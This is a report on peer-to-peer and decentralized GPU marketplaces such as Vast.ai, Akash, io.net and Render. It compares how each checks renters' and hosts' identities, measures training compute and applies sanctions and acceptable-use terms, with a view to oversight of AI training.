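# Peer-to-peer and decentralized GPU marketplaces: identity checks, sanctions, abuse and training compute

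## How GPU marketplaces work

A GPU marketplace is a platform that matches people who want to rent graphics processing units (GPUs) with independent owners. GPUs are chips that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers built them to draw images, but they later proved just as useful for training and running AI models. The owner is called the host, and the customer is called the renter. The platform does not need to own any GPUs itself. Vast.ai, Akash, io.net and Render all work this way, though they differ a good deal in who runs them and how they handle payments.

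These platforms exist because a lot of hardware sits idle. According to its *Developer Technical Guides*, io.net draws on unused GPUs in data centers, cryptocurrency mines and gaming computers. In Coinage's *Why Akash Network Is Building An Airbnb For The Cloud*, Akash founder Greg Osuri compares his network to Airbnb, with spare processors in place of spare bedrooms. A host who has already paid for a card gains from any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep, so hosts can often charge less than a company that has a data center to pay off.

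Access is also quick. On Akash, offers typically reach the renter within two minutes, and the software starts within about a minute of the renter sending it. But renters give up consistency. In *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found Vast.ai's performance and reliability unpredictable, and thought the platform suited mainly individual developers and hobbyists.

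### What a conventional cloud can see

On Amazon Web Services or a similar cloud, one firm owns the machines, keeps the customer's account, sends the bill, logs the customer's IP address, and can look inside the machine or switch it off. Akash Network's technical proposal *Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)* points out that Amazon's employees could inspect a customer's application, and that customers trust the company not to allow this because its brand is at stake.

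This concentration makes provider-level oversight possible. The firm that supplies compute can identify its customer, notice a large or suspicious job, and stop or report it. Identifying the customer depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the firm establishes who the customer is, usually from an identity document or company records, and screens the name against official lists. An email address and a working credit card are not enough for a KYC check, although the card leaves a trail to a bank that has probably done its own check.

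*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes how much AI policy relies on this arrangement. If capable models need enormous computing clusters, only a few companies can build them, and regulators know which ones to watch. Kembery doubts that this assumption will last, partly because training may spread to smaller and more scattered machines. A cloud firm that holds all this information may also never examine it, and in the marketplaces there may be no single party that holds it.

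### Measuring the size of a job

To notice a large job, somebody has to measure it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total count of these:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{time}$$

An H100, a common Nvidia data-center chip, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips never reach their peak for long, because they wait for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of peak. A 30-day run (about 2.59 million seconds) on eight H100s then comes to 8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶), or roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

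A supplier knows most of these terms without looking at the customer's work. The number of chips and the hours come from its own billing records, and the peak speed comes from a data sheet. Only the share of peak achieved requires inspecting the machine, and assuming 100 percent gives an upper limit, here about 2 × 10²² FLOP. But the supplier can count only the chips it rents out itself. The share achieved tends to fall when chips exchange results over slow connections, a problem that low-communication training is meant to solve.

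US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip rather than a training run. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives the same result, because the chip does twice as many of them at half the length. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that many hosts own, has a TPP of about 5,300. TPP measures how fast a chip can work, not how long it ran or what it was used for.

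### Vast.ai: a company in the middle

Vast.ai has the simplest design and is the most like an ordinary online shop. As of late 2026, a renter creates an account, confirms an email address by clicking a link, and adds at least $5 by credit card or through a cryptocurrency payment firm. The renter then searches the listings by chip, price or network speed and chooses a machine to rent. The work runs in a container, a sealed package of programs and files that shares the core of the host's operating system. The job starts quickly if the host's machine already has a copy of the package; otherwise, the download can take ten minutes to an hour.

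When a renter clicks to rent a machine on Vast.ai, the host's offer becomes a contract. The price, hardware and end date then stay fixed, even if the host changes or withdraws the listing. Vast.ai deducts the charges from the renter's prepaid balance while the job runs.

Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, postal addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details among the information the company may collect from customers. The company also records the IP addresses of visitors to its site and reserves the right to pass personal information to law enforcement. Users are not required to provide personal information, but those who refuse may be unable to use some features.

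Vast.ai gives hosts neither a renter's name nor an established way to message them. But most jobs require the renter to connect directly to the host's machine, so the host receives the renter's network address. Containers keep renters out of one another's files but are a much weaker barrier against the host, who owns the computer. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai argues largely that hosts have "limited incentive" to look at renters' files, because building a reputation takes time and finding anything valuable takes resources. This is probably right for most jobs, but it implies that hosts are able to look.

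Renters also know little about hosts. Nanos and colleagues could see only that the machine they had rented was in Czechia, and had to look up its network address to guess which firm was behind it.

So Vast.ai knows the customer, but the workload runs on the host's machine. Vast.ai can still tell from its billing that one account has rented many GPUs for a month, which is much of what it needs to notice a large job. It is also in a position to end any job, because it runs the accounts, the balances and the hosting software. The renter can delete a job at any time, and running jobs stop when the balance reaches zero. A cheaper, interruptible job pauses when somebody else bids more for the machine. Hosts promise to stay online until the contract ends and lose reliability score if they don't, but nothing physically prevents them from unplugging the machine.

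### Akash: an auction on a blockchain

Akash replaces the company in the middle with a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Users need a wallet, a cryptographic key pair that holds cryptocurrency and can serve as an account without a name. The network is permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the software's rules can join without an operator's approval.

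Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes how a renter leases hardware. The renter writes a file that lists the hardware needed and the highest acceptable price, then pays a deposit of about $5 or more into escrow, an account that the blockchain's software controls. This opens an order, which stays on the ledger for about five minutes. Hosts, which Akash calls providers, bid at or below the renter's maximum, usually through automated software. The renter picks a bid, and the ledger records a lease between the two.

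The renter waits until then to send the host the manifest, the detailed description of what to run. The host's machine fetches the software and starts it. From that point, the escrow account pays the host with every new block of the ledger, about once every six seconds. A bid of one cent per block equals about $6 an hour.

A host commits its hardware before it has seen the program, so it cannot turn down a job for its content at the bidding stage and can only end the lease afterwards. Akash's own materials conflict on whether the public can see the manifest. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes it as a public document on the blockchain, but in the account of the lifecycle it is sent directly to the host, while the ledger holds the order, the price and the parties' addresses. The second version looks more reliable because it is more detailed and fits the instructions in Akash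 Network's *Lease Management*, which show hosts how to read the manifests on their own machines.

If a renter pays from a crypto wallet, there may be no party to the rental who knows the renter's name. The payment record is public but identifies the parties only by wallet address. The host receives the workload and can see the network address from which the renter connects.

Most people who use Akash's web application, however, do not bring their own wallet. The network now offers two applications, which use the same auction. According to Akash Network, the managed one lets renters log in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account and handles the escrow for them. Console Air requires renters to bring a wallet and sign every transaction. Akash Network's *Choosing your Console* explains that they can run it on their own computers. The wallet features moved to Console Air on May 18,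 2026, according to Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air*. The operator of the managed application holds an email address and a card payment, and because it controls the wallet behind the account, it should also be able to close the renter's jobs.

Akash describes three ways for a job to end: the renter closes it, the escrow runs out, or the host closes it. The list does not include closure by a central operator. Until June 2026, a host could always end a lease without warning. Under the change in Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, the two sides can now agree on a notice period of between one hour and 30 days, during which the host must keep the job running and still receives full payment. Akash introduced the notice period for maintenance and the retirement of old machines, but it applies whatever the host's reason. A host that has agreed to one and then discovers something alarming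 therefore cannot close the lease on the ledger until the period is over. The standard codes that hosts attach to a closure cover instability, planned decommissioning, a missing manifest and an unspecified category, but there is no code for abuse.

In 2026, Akash also began letting renters request a machine whose processor encrypts its own memory, so that even the owner cannot read it. Osuri, in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, concedes that protection against a prying host used to rest on reputation, audits and the assumption that hosts had neither the time nor the incentive to inspect a container. Few hosts offer the new option, and requesting it does not prove that the encryption is genuine. Akash is still building the tools to verify that. The encryption clearly benefits a hospital with patient records, but it also shuts out the host, the only party on Akash that could otherwise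 have examined an anonymous renter's workload. The host can still end the lease, but it would have only the job's size and length to go on.

### io.net and Render: tokens with an organization in front

io.net has a cryptocurrency of its own, yet to the renter it feels much like Vast.ai. In io.net's *Start Using IO Cloud*, the renter signs in with a Google, Apple or GitHub account or a one-time code sent by email. The renter then buys prepaid credits, by credit card or from a wallet on the Solana blockchain, and picks a type of machine and a location. From a control panel the renter can extend the job or terminate it. For larger or specialized clusters the renter writes to the sales team, and io.net's staff set the cluster up.

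The company therefore holds the sign-in details, purchase records and list of running clusters, while the hosts hold the hardware. io.net's software assigns customers to machines, and because the software is closed, outsiders cannot check how it does this. In June 2026 the company also began letting AI agents rent and pay for GPUs with no human involved, according to *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (2026) from Own Your Mind, a newsletter that tracks these networks. A sign-in record is less useful for identifying a customer when software does the renting, unless the company ties the agent to a person.

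Jules Urbach, who runs the graphics software company OTOY, conceived Render in 2009 as a way for artists to borrow other people's graphics cards. According to Render Network, the first public token sale was in October 2017 and the public launch was in April 2020. In 2023 OTOY handed stewardship of the network to a foundation in the Cayman Islands, but OTOY still runs the largest service on it.

Render Network's *Creators and Node Operators* explains that a customer logs in with an OTOY account and uploads a three-dimensional scene. The customer sets the parameters, chooses a speed and price tier, and adds funds. Hosts' machines compute the images, and the customer approves the frames or asks for a different machine to redo them. The workload is a scene file for one of three rendering programs, so it offers far fewer opportunities for misuse than a container that can run anything. Rendering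 also suits scattered hardware unusually well because one machine can finish its frame without waiting for another, whereas training an AI model is much harder to divide.

That limit no longer covers the whole network. In December 2025 Render launched Dispersed, an AI branch that runs containers. Dispersed's *From Render Farms to AI Compute* describes it as building on the rendering system's methods for matching jobs to mixed hardware. Its first trials used gaming cards, and a later proposal by Render Network added data-center chips such as the H100, because some leading image and video models do not run on consumer machines. In May 2026 it began letting GPU owners outside the United States and Canada apply to join (Dispersed, 2026).

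Renters on Render do not pay individual hosts directly. Render Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a 5 percent fee on completed jobs, after which the network uses the remaining receipts to buy and destroy its own tokens. Hosts earn newly issued tokens on a preset schedule. When the foundation wrote this, outsiders could not match a job to the tokens destroyed for it. Whoever runs the service keeps the job records, which for most rendering work is OTOY, whereas on Akash anyone can follow a lease from deposit to closure.

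### Hardware, payment and control

People tend to call all of these platforms decentralized, but the word has at least three meanings. Many different hosts may own the hardware, renters may be able to pay without a bank or card company, or there may be no organization that decides who takes part and what runs where. Platforms combine these features differently.

| Platform | Hardware | Payment | Control |
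|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cloud | One firm | Card or invoice, to the firm | The firm |
| Vast.ai | Independent hosts | Card or cryptocurrency, into a balance the company keeps | The company |
| io.net | Independent hosts | Card or cryptocurrency, into credits the company keeps | The company |
| Render | Independent hosts, after approval | Customer funds an account; hosts earn tokens | Foundation admits hosts; OTOY runs the main service |
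| Akash, managed console | Independent hosts | Card, to the console's operator | Operator controls accounts; the auction stays open |
| Akash, own wallet | Independent hosts | Tokens, into escrow on the blockchain | No central operator |

Every marketplace in the table has the first kind of decentralization, and their advertising emphasizes it, but it matters least for knowing the customer. Vast.ai and io.net can learn just as much about a renter who signs up on their websites no matter how many hosts they have or where those hosts are. Cryptocurrency makes some difference because it removes the bank's record of a name, but the company still has the account and can close it. An organization can sometimes control a token too. Render Foundation has kept the power to freeze its own, which it describes as a safeguard against software faults.

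Akash differs from the rest in who controls it. In June 2026 the newsletter Own Your Mind scored 14 networks on how far they could run without any single organization, and gave Akash 12 points out of 20, io.net 10 and Render 6. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the newsletter used its own judgment and its own scale, and its publisher owns both Akash's and Render's tokens. The ordering does match how the three systems work. However, the scale mostly measures whether anyone can become a host, and a network could be stricter or laxer with renters than with hosts.

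Renters also use Akash's open access less than its reputation suggests. Akash Network's *Console Split*, the April 2026 proposal to separate the two applications, attributes over 85 percent of spending on the console to credit card users. The figure excludes renters who use the blockchain through other tools, so the share for the whole network could be lower.

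## What identity checks the platforms describe

A card payment can be traced to a bank, but it does not by itself tell a marketplace who the customer is. The most direct evidence of whether marketplaces ask customers who they are comes from their published sign-up guides, host guides, privacy policies and terms of service. Hosts and renters go through different procedures, so each platform's checks on the two groups need to be considered separately. It is partly true that platforms look harder at hosts, as one might expect given that hosts, unlike renters, receive money.

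Platforms mostly apply the word "verified" to machines, which causes some confusion. Machine verification tests whether a host's hardware works as advertised, and does not identify the machine's owner or renter. Many of the guides are undated, so rules below without another date are those the platforms had online in late 2026.

### Vast.ai

Vast.ai requires little from renters beyond a confirmed email address and a prepaid balance. According to Vast.ai's *Billing* guide, Stripe handles card payments, while BitPay and Crypto.com handle cryptocurrency. Card numbers go directly to Stripe, and Vast.ai does not see or store them. If a renter leaves the invoice details blank, the invoice shows only the account's email address. Renters can also send credit to another user's account, so the person who paid may not be the person who rents. The billing history lists these transfers.

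Vast.ai may therefore have no confirmed name for a renter. If anyone has verified the payer's identity, it is probably the card's bank or one of the payment firms.

Under its *Privacy Policy* of June 18, 2025, Vast.ai may request a date of birth and other personal details, and may compare accounts to find one user behind several names. It keeps a history of changes to account details to investigate fraud, and lists monitoring suspicious transactions among its reasons for processing European users' data. But the policy doesn't specify a level of spending or number of GPUs at which Vast.ai would ask a renter for a document. It also still has the words "insert hyperlink" where a link to a data protection agreement belongs, which suggests that part of it is template text. Vast.ai's staff may not do everything the policy allows.

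Hosts face a stricter procedure. Vast.ai's recruiting page for hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, lists five steps and includes identity verification in the first, before the hosting agreement and the software. The step appears to apply to everyone, from a person with one workstation at home to a firm with a full data center. The page does not describe the verification. It could be a passport and a selfie, or little more than the details a payment firm collects before it sends anyone money.

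Vast.ai pays hosts through firms such as Stripe, PayPal and Wise. Its *Guide to Taxes* tells hosts on Stripe to keep their name, address and tax number current. US hosts who use Wise must send Vast.ai a W-9, a tax form certifying their name and taxpayer number. Stripe's *Acceptable verification documents by country* shows what a payment firm may ask for. In Brazil, for example, Stripe looks for a legal name, date of birth, tax number and usually a photograph.

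Firms with at least five GPU servers can also apply for data-center status, which gives them a blue label and a higher place in search results. For this status, Vast.ai does list the documents it requires. The business must be registered and up to date with its filings, its owners must show government identification such as a passport, and a contract or invoice must link the business to the data center that houses the machines. These requirements are recognizably a KYC check on a business, even without a certificate. Vast.ai's technical documentation also requires an active certificate such as ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but *Become a Certified Data Center* only encourages one.

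Renters do not see the result of this check. SemiAnalysis found that renters can filter for data-center hosts and follow a particular data center by its ID number, but cannot learn who runs it.

An automated system awards the "verified" label to Vast.ai machines based on their uptime, their hardware and network, their score on a benchmark of typical AI work, and demand from renters for that kind of machine. Vast.ai favors machines that are online at least 99.99 percent of the time. System memory must be at least 95 percent of the combined memory on the machine's GPUs, so a machine with eight 96-gigabyte GPUs needs about 730 gigabytes. A machine with eight GPUs is more likely to qualify than one with a single GPU of the same model.

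The demand criterion shows especially clearly that the label is not about identity. A machine can meet every technical requirement and stay unverified because few renters want its model of card. It can also lose the label over a failing disk and regain it after the repair. A host who has shown Vast.ai a passport might own a verified machine with eight new GPUs and an unverified one with an old card. The host's conduct affects the label only in that Vast.ai may remove it for detected abuse or policy violations.

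### Akash

On Akash, the check on a renter depends on how they pay. The managed console has changed its rules for new users at least twice since 2025. Akash Network's *Console* (2025), a July proposal, describes a free trial that anybody could start without signing up or presenting a card. Akash completed the proposal in November 2025, which required an account and a valid credit card and raised the free credit from $10 to $100.

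By late 2026 Akash had apparently dropped the card requirement again. According to Akash Network's *Quick Start*, a newcomer needs only an email address or a Google or GitHub account, though the free credit has shrunk to $1. The *Console Onboarding Guide* confirms that no card is needed to begin. *Getting Started* still lists a card as required, "for identity verification only", but this is probably left over from 2025, because the two guides that omit it go through the sign-up screen by screen. Akash uses "identity verification" there to mean having a working card, which is much less than a KYC check.

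Akash also limits what a trial user can do. Jobs end after 24 hours, and the more powerful GPUs, from the RTX 4090 up to data-center chips like the H100 and B200, are unavailable until the renter adds a payment method. (The onboarding guide describes a stricter limit, with only CPUs available during the trial.) The chatbot that Akash offers as a template costs about $1.50 an hour, so a dollar would not cover one hour of it. Akash thus restricts how much unidentified newcomers can use instead of checking who they are. Once the renter adds a payment card, every type of GPU becomes available, and the guides mention no further identity check.

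A renter who uses a crypto wallet gives Akash no name, email address or card. Akash Network's *Deploy with Console Air* lists what the renter needs: a wallet, a running copy of the software, and at least one AKT, the network's own token. The 24-hour limit does not apply to these renters. In its proposal to separate the two applications, Akash Network promised wallet users "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain", and argued that removing this route would look like a retreat from the network's permissionless roots. A wallet is not always anonymous, since its owner may have bought the tokens from an exchange that checks its customers, but Akash takes no part in that check.

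Hosts can join Akash just as freely. A host describes itself in provider attributes, short entries on the public ledger that renters can use to filter bids. Akash Network's *Provider Attributes* includes entries for the host's organization, email address, country, city, type of building and hardware. The host writes all of these itself and can name any organization it likes.

Akash's remedy for false entries is the audited attribute. Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020) borrowed the idea from PGP, an email encryption system whose users vouch for one another's keys. It works in four steps:

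1. An accreditor, meaning someone whom both hosts and renters trust, checks a host.
2. The accreditor signs a list of the host's attributes and publishes it on the ledger.
3. A renter names that accreditor in the file that describes the job.
4. The auction then admits only hosts that carry the accreditor's signature.

Anyone can become an auditor on Akash without permission. In an older thread on Akash's archived forum, *Provider*, a host who wanted an audit learned that anyone could attach any attribute to any host for any reason, and that Akash itself signed only its own hosts. The ledger records which address made each signature, but a renter can rely on a signature only after finding out who owns that address and what they checked. Akash Network's *Audited Attributes* explains how a renter picks an auditor, but a renter who does not pick one gets bids from all hosts.

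Akash Network announced that an outside firm, Moultrie Audits, had launched bronze, silver and gold audits, and that any audit involving sensitive information would require a signed contract first.

The official audit is mostly technical. Akash Network's *Provider Audit* describes the only route to the official badge. The host states its organization, email address, website and location, and joins Akash's channel on the chat service Discord under a matching username. It also needs a domain it controls, upload and download speeds of at least 500 megabits per second, and normally at least 64 processor cores. The host then runs a benchmark for about an hour, and reviewers compare the results with the hardware it has declared. They do not require a passport or a company record. A successful audit gives a reviewer good reason to think that the machines perform and that someone answers messages,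 but it does not establish that the named organization appears in any company register.

Akash's developers have proposed a system that would go further. Akash Network's *AEP-86* criticizes the present audit because a host either has the badge or lacks it, and because everything waits on a few human reviewers. The proposal would replace the badge with five levels, numbered so that zero is the most trusted:

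| Level | What the host would show | Accepted proof of identity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A registered, reachable machine | None |
| 3 | Officially signed software and a known operator | Business registration, internet domain or digital credential |
| 2 | Tested hardware and a confirmed location | Business registration or digital credential |
| 1 | A long record of reliable service | Business registration or digital credential |
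| 0 | An independent inspection of the site | Business registration |

Even here, the Level 3 identity requirement is loose. Controlling a domain shows that someone can edit a website, and many domain sellers hide the owner's name from the public. Under the proposal itself, a domain is not enough from Level 2 upward.

The network would have to approve auditors by vote, and each auditor would deposit between 1,000 and 100,000 AKT, which it could lose for a false report. If two auditors' ratings of the same host differed by more than one level, the system would cancel both findings and freeze both deposits. The auditor would keep the evidence of identity, and only a digital fingerprint of it would appear on the ledger. Hosts at Level 4 could still bid for any job whose renter had not set a minimum level. The proposal contains no levels for renters.

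Akash had not adopted this system by late 2026, as far as its published plans show. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* lists proposals completed as late as October 27, 2026, but AEP-86 is not among them. A test release of Akash's software, listed as *github akash-network/node v2.1.0-alpha.aep86.0*, includes functions for auditors, deposits and bid filtering, so developers have written at least some of the code.

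### io.net and Render

io.net's sign-in and payment methods do not establish a renter's legal name. Since October 1, 2025, however, customers who want "bare metal" (a whole machine without a layer of the platform's software in between) have had to contact the sales team instead of ordering it themselves. A salesperson is likely to learn which company is calling, though io.net has not said that this is why it made the change.

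The fullest list of conditions for hosts covers block rewards, the tokens that io.net issues every hour to owners who keep their machines available. According to io.net's *Overview*, the device must have been online for the past five hours, have an adequate internet connection, and be a model that io.net rewards. The owner must also lock up a stake, a deposit of io.net's tokens that the owner can lose for bad behavior. In April 2025 the minimum stake for a current Apple desktop chip was 200 tokens. Just before each payment, io.net tests again whether the device is online and can complete a set computing task.

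These conditions do not include an identity check. The account needs a valid wallet on the Solana blockchain, and io.net will not pay rewards or earnings to a deposit address at a cryptocurrency exchange. The company says this is because claiming the tokens requires a wallet that can interact with its software. But exchanges have usually identified their customers, and anyone can create a self-held wallet without giving a name, so the rule removes one possible link between a host and a real person. io.net could still ask for more information when a host first registers, since the conditions for rewards do not fully describe sign-up.

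io.net's architecture guide, in the same documentation, refers to hardware from "verified partners" without explaining what was verified. Its *Privacy Policy* took effect on September 14, 2023, nine months before the first block reward in June 2024, so it predates much of the system it covers.

Render is the only one of the four main platforms where hosts must apply and be approved before joining. This lets the operator ask applicants for their names and turn people away, which Akash cannot do. But the application is not itself a KYC check, because the operator can decide based on hardware alone. Customers who want images rendered need only an OTOY account with funds in it. Requiring so little is easier to defend for scene files than it would be for general computing.

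### Clore.ai and MicroDC

At Clore.ai, a smaller marketplace, a renter enters an email address and a password, confirms the address, and can then deposit funds and rent, according to the company's *FAQ*. Clore.ai accepts Bitcoin, its own token and two tokens tied to the dollar, but no cards. Unlike card payments on Vast.ai, these payments therefore don't involve a bank or card company. Clore.ai routes connections through its own servers, so it can see the network address from which a renter connects.

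Clore.ai also calls some servers "unverified", meaning they have not completed its hardware verification and may be less reliable or differ slightly from their listing. As at Vast.ai, the label describes the machine rather than its host. In *Clore*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe the platform's hosts as hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners, and criticize the platform for lacking basic security features. They had trouble signing up but do not attribute this to an identity check.

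At the other extreme, MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in March, require anyone who wants to host or rent to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government-issued identity document, and pass a liveness check. This usually involves recording a short video or taking a photograph on the spot to show that a living person who matches the document is present. False information can lead to immediate termination and a report to the authorities. The same account can host and rent, so renters face the same checks as hosts.

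MicroDC's terms show that a marketplace with independent hosts can write such a rule, but not that it can attract many customers with one. A platform with few users can easily check all of them.

### Hosts and renters compared

| Platform | Renter check | Host check | How renters pay | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Confirmed email address | Identity verification; company records and owner's ID for data-center status | Card or cryptocurrency | Guides undated; privacy policy June 2025 |
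| Akash, managed console | Email, Google or GitHub login; payment method for powerful GPUs | Self-declared details; optional audit | Card | Undated, from after the May 2026 split |
| Akash, own wallet | None | Self-declared details; optional audit | Tokens | Undated, from after the May 2026 split |
| io.net | Google, Apple or GitHub login, or emailed code | For rewards: wallet, stake and machine tests | Card or cryptocurrency | Guides undated, with notices from 2025; privacy policy September 2023 |
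| Render | OTOY account | Application and approval | Funds added to an account | Dispersed May 2026; main service undated |
| Clore.ai | Confirmed email address | Hardware verification | Cryptocurrency only | Undated |
| MicroDC | Email, phone, government ID and liveness check | Same as for renters | Prepaid balance | March 2026 |

As expected, Vast.ai clearly checks hosts more closely than renters. Akash and io.net do so only if tests of machines count, since a host there may have to pass a benchmark or lock up a deposit but never prove its identity. On Akash's managed console, renters who pay by card are checked more closely than unaudited hosts, because they have at least dealt with a bank, while the hosts have only filled in a form about themselves.

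There are ordinary commercial reasons for this pattern. Renters pay in advance, so a platform loses little if one of them vanishes, but a dishonest host can collect money for hardware that does not exist or copy a customer's files. When Akash proposed audited attributes in 2020, it said the purpose was to filter out bad actors among hosts. Checking every host is also a much smaller job than checking every renter, because there are far fewer hosts. Vast.ai advertises "hundreds of hosts" and, on the renting side, more than 120,000 developers, researchers and enterprises.

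These checks protect renters and the platform from hosts. Provider-level oversight needs information about renters, because they decide what to train and how much compute to use. A marketplace could check every host's passport and still be unable to identify someone who had rented a thousand of their GPUs.

### The limits of published rules

The platforms' actual checks may be stricter or laxer than their published rules. A company can require identity verification on a web page and then approve most applicants without it. Akash's guides conflict on whether a trial needs a card, which shows that a page can be out of date even on a simple rule. Vast.ai describes its machine verification as fully automated, but adds that staff may have to clear an error by hand if the system misses a repair.

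The documents may also understate the checks. Companies rarely publish their fraud controls, since the details would help the people those controls are meant to catch. Vast.ai could be blocking accounts that share a card or a network address, or calling anyone who suddenly rents 500 GPUs, without mentioning it in a sign-up guide. Payment firms also run their own screening. A manual review might begin when a renter's spending reaches a certain amount, a host complains, or a payment fails. In the documents described here, none of the six platforms states which of these events, if any, would prompt a request for a renter's passport.

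An outsider could learn more by opening accounts as a self-identified researcher and recording each request for information, or by asking the platforms how many renters they have asked for documents and how many they have refused. The test accounts would mostly show how a platform treats small, well-behaved customers.

### The case for light checks

Privacy is the most obvious argument for asking renters for little identification. Most of them are doing nothing that needs supervision, and storing their passport scans tempts thieves and creates a risk of leaks that a platform avoids by not collecting them. A startup may not want a marketplace to know what it is working on, and a researcher in a repressive country may have stronger reasons to stay anonymous.

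Cryptocurrency also lets people rent GPUs if they have no bank card or live in a country that card companies serve badly. A demanding sign-up process is most likely to put off students and hobbyists, who are among those who gain most from cheap, quick rentals. But wallets can put people off too. Akash Network says its console originally accepted only wallets, and that it added card payments because wallets caused so much friction for ordinary developers.

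Cost matters too, particularly for a small platform. MicroDC keeps 10 to 15 percent of the payment for each completed job. At that rate, a customer who spends $5, the minimum deposit on Vast.ai, brings in 50 to 75 cents. If an outside firm charged $2 to check one person's documents (an assumed price), the check would cost much more than that. Checking 120,000 renters would cost $240,000, compared with under $2,000 for several hundred hosts.

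But the cost of a check matters much less for large rentals. A renter who takes eight H100s for 30 days, at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour, spends $11,520. The platform would keep between $1,152 and $1,728 of that, so a $2 check would hardly reduce its revenue. Cost is therefore a good argument against identifying everyone, but not against identifying customers who rent a lot. Platforms already vary their requirements in this way. Akash gives newcomers weak hardware until they add a card, and Vast.ai demands company records only from hosts that want data-center status. A company-run marketplace could likewise ask for a document above a certain number of GPU-hours. This would work only if the platform combined usage across each customer's accounts, which Vast.ai's privacy policy already permits it to attempt.

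The argument that identity checks would reduce access is also weaker than it appears, because requiring identity documents and requiring bank cards exclude different people. A student with a passport but no card could pass a document check and pay in cryptocurrency. People who have neither, or whose documents the checking firm does not recognize, would lose out, but they could still rent small amounts if checks applied only above a threshold.

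Privacy concerns are harder to address. A marketplace can keep a renter's name from the host, as Vast.ai does, but this does not help renters who fear the platform itself or the governments that can demand its records. Any threshold for identity checks would reduce these renters' privacy, and whether that is justified depends on how much harm an unidentified customer could do with compute above the threshold.

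Fraud gives platforms their own reason to check identities more closely. *Why do I need to complete KYC*, from ishosting, says that staff used to handle moderation themselves, and that the company introduced identity checks after AI brought it hundreds of suspicious people with stolen or generated documents and cards. The company, which is a web host and not a GPU marketplace, says a check usually takes five minutes. It has an interest in making the checks sound necessary, and it gives no figures on whether fraud fell afterwards. If people can generate convincing documents, an uploaded passport is also weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. This is presumably why MicroDC adds a liveness check, although generated video may in time weaken that as well.

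All of these replies depend on a company to do the checking. Vast.ai, io.net and the operator of Akash's managed console could each start asking for documents at any time. A renter who uses Akash with a wallet deals with no such company, so a check would have to come from the hosts or from the network's rules. AEP-86 describes most of the necessary process, since its auditors would examine a host's documents privately and publish only a fingerprint. In principle, auditors could do the same for renters, and cautious hosts could bid only for renters who had been checked. Akash has not proposed this. If the check were optional, hosts that required it would lose business to hosts that did not.

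## Sanctions and acceptable-use rules

A marketplace that doesn't know a renter's name may still have rules about who can rent and for what purpose. US sanctions bar US companies and residents from most kinds of business with a few embargoed places and with anyone on the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of Specially Designated Nationals. Platforms pass these prohibitions on to users in their terms of service. Enforcing them requires sanctions screening, which means comparing a customer's name, location or wallet with the official lists, so a platform can screen only the details it has collected.

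### What the terms forbid

Overclock Labs, the company that developed Akash, put a fairly typical sanctions clause in its *Terms of Service* for Akash Homenode, last updated on February 18, 2026. Homenode lets people rent out an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 from home, so these terms bind hosts. Each host declares that it is not a "Prohibited Person", a term that covers citizens and residents of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the occupied regions of Ukraine, people who connect from those places, and anyone on OFAC's list. Hosts also accept the separate terms of Akash's console.

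SF Compute, a marketplace for time on GPU clusters, asks for a broader declaration in its *Terms of Service* of November 18, 2025. The declaration adds Russia, Belarus and Venezuela to the excluded countries and covers the customer and its affiliates, directors, employees and service providers. It also includes the Commerce Department's Denied Persons List and Entity List, which restrict who may receive US technology. Homenode's definition mentions only the Treasury's list, so a company that appears only on the Entity List could truthfully make Homenode's declaration but not SF Compute's.

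NEAR AI (2026), which rents out computing in encrypted memory, excludes nationals and residents of embargoed places and anyone on a US restricted-party list. It also reserves the right to require KYC checks. RunPod, a GPU cloud that has rented out other owners' machines alongside its own, has a similar clause. A false declaration to RunPod is grounds for immediate suspension, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in a public tracker of companies' terms.

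Some of these clauses go further than US sanctions. Sanctions on Iran depend mainly on where a person lives, but an Iranian citizen who has lived in Canada for 20 years could not truthfully make the Homenode or NEAR AI declaration. Overclock Labs, SF Compute and NEAR AI still exclude Syria, although the United States ended its general sanctions program there in June 2025. US export controls on Syria outlasted the sanctions, so the exclusion may reflect caution rather than neglect.

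Vast.ai's terms cover acceptable use, according to *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*, the company's index of its own website. Vast.ai is a US company, so US sanctions bind it regardless of its terms. The terms of Render Network Foundation's bounty program, which pays people for completing tasks, exclude anyone in a place under Cayman, US, European Union or United Nations sanctions. That rule covers the foundation's own payments, not GPU rentals.

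The platforms forbid much the same uses. TensorDock, another GPU marketplace, prohibits malware, unauthorized access to any system and intercepting traffic, but makes an exception for malicious software with a "dual-use purpose", which leaves room for security research. SF Compute prohibits cryptocurrency mining, and NEAR AI allows it only with written permission. Mining attracts people paying with stolen cards because it turns rented hardware directly into money.

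NEAR AI also forbids customers from developing AI models that compete with its services or with the models it offers. Of these rules, only this one restricts training itself, and its purpose is commercial. Neither SF Compute's nor NEAR AI's use restrictions cap the size of a training run. SF Compute can suspend a customer whose heavy use slows the system for others, but a very large job that didn't slow it would not break that rule.

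### How a platform could enforce its rules

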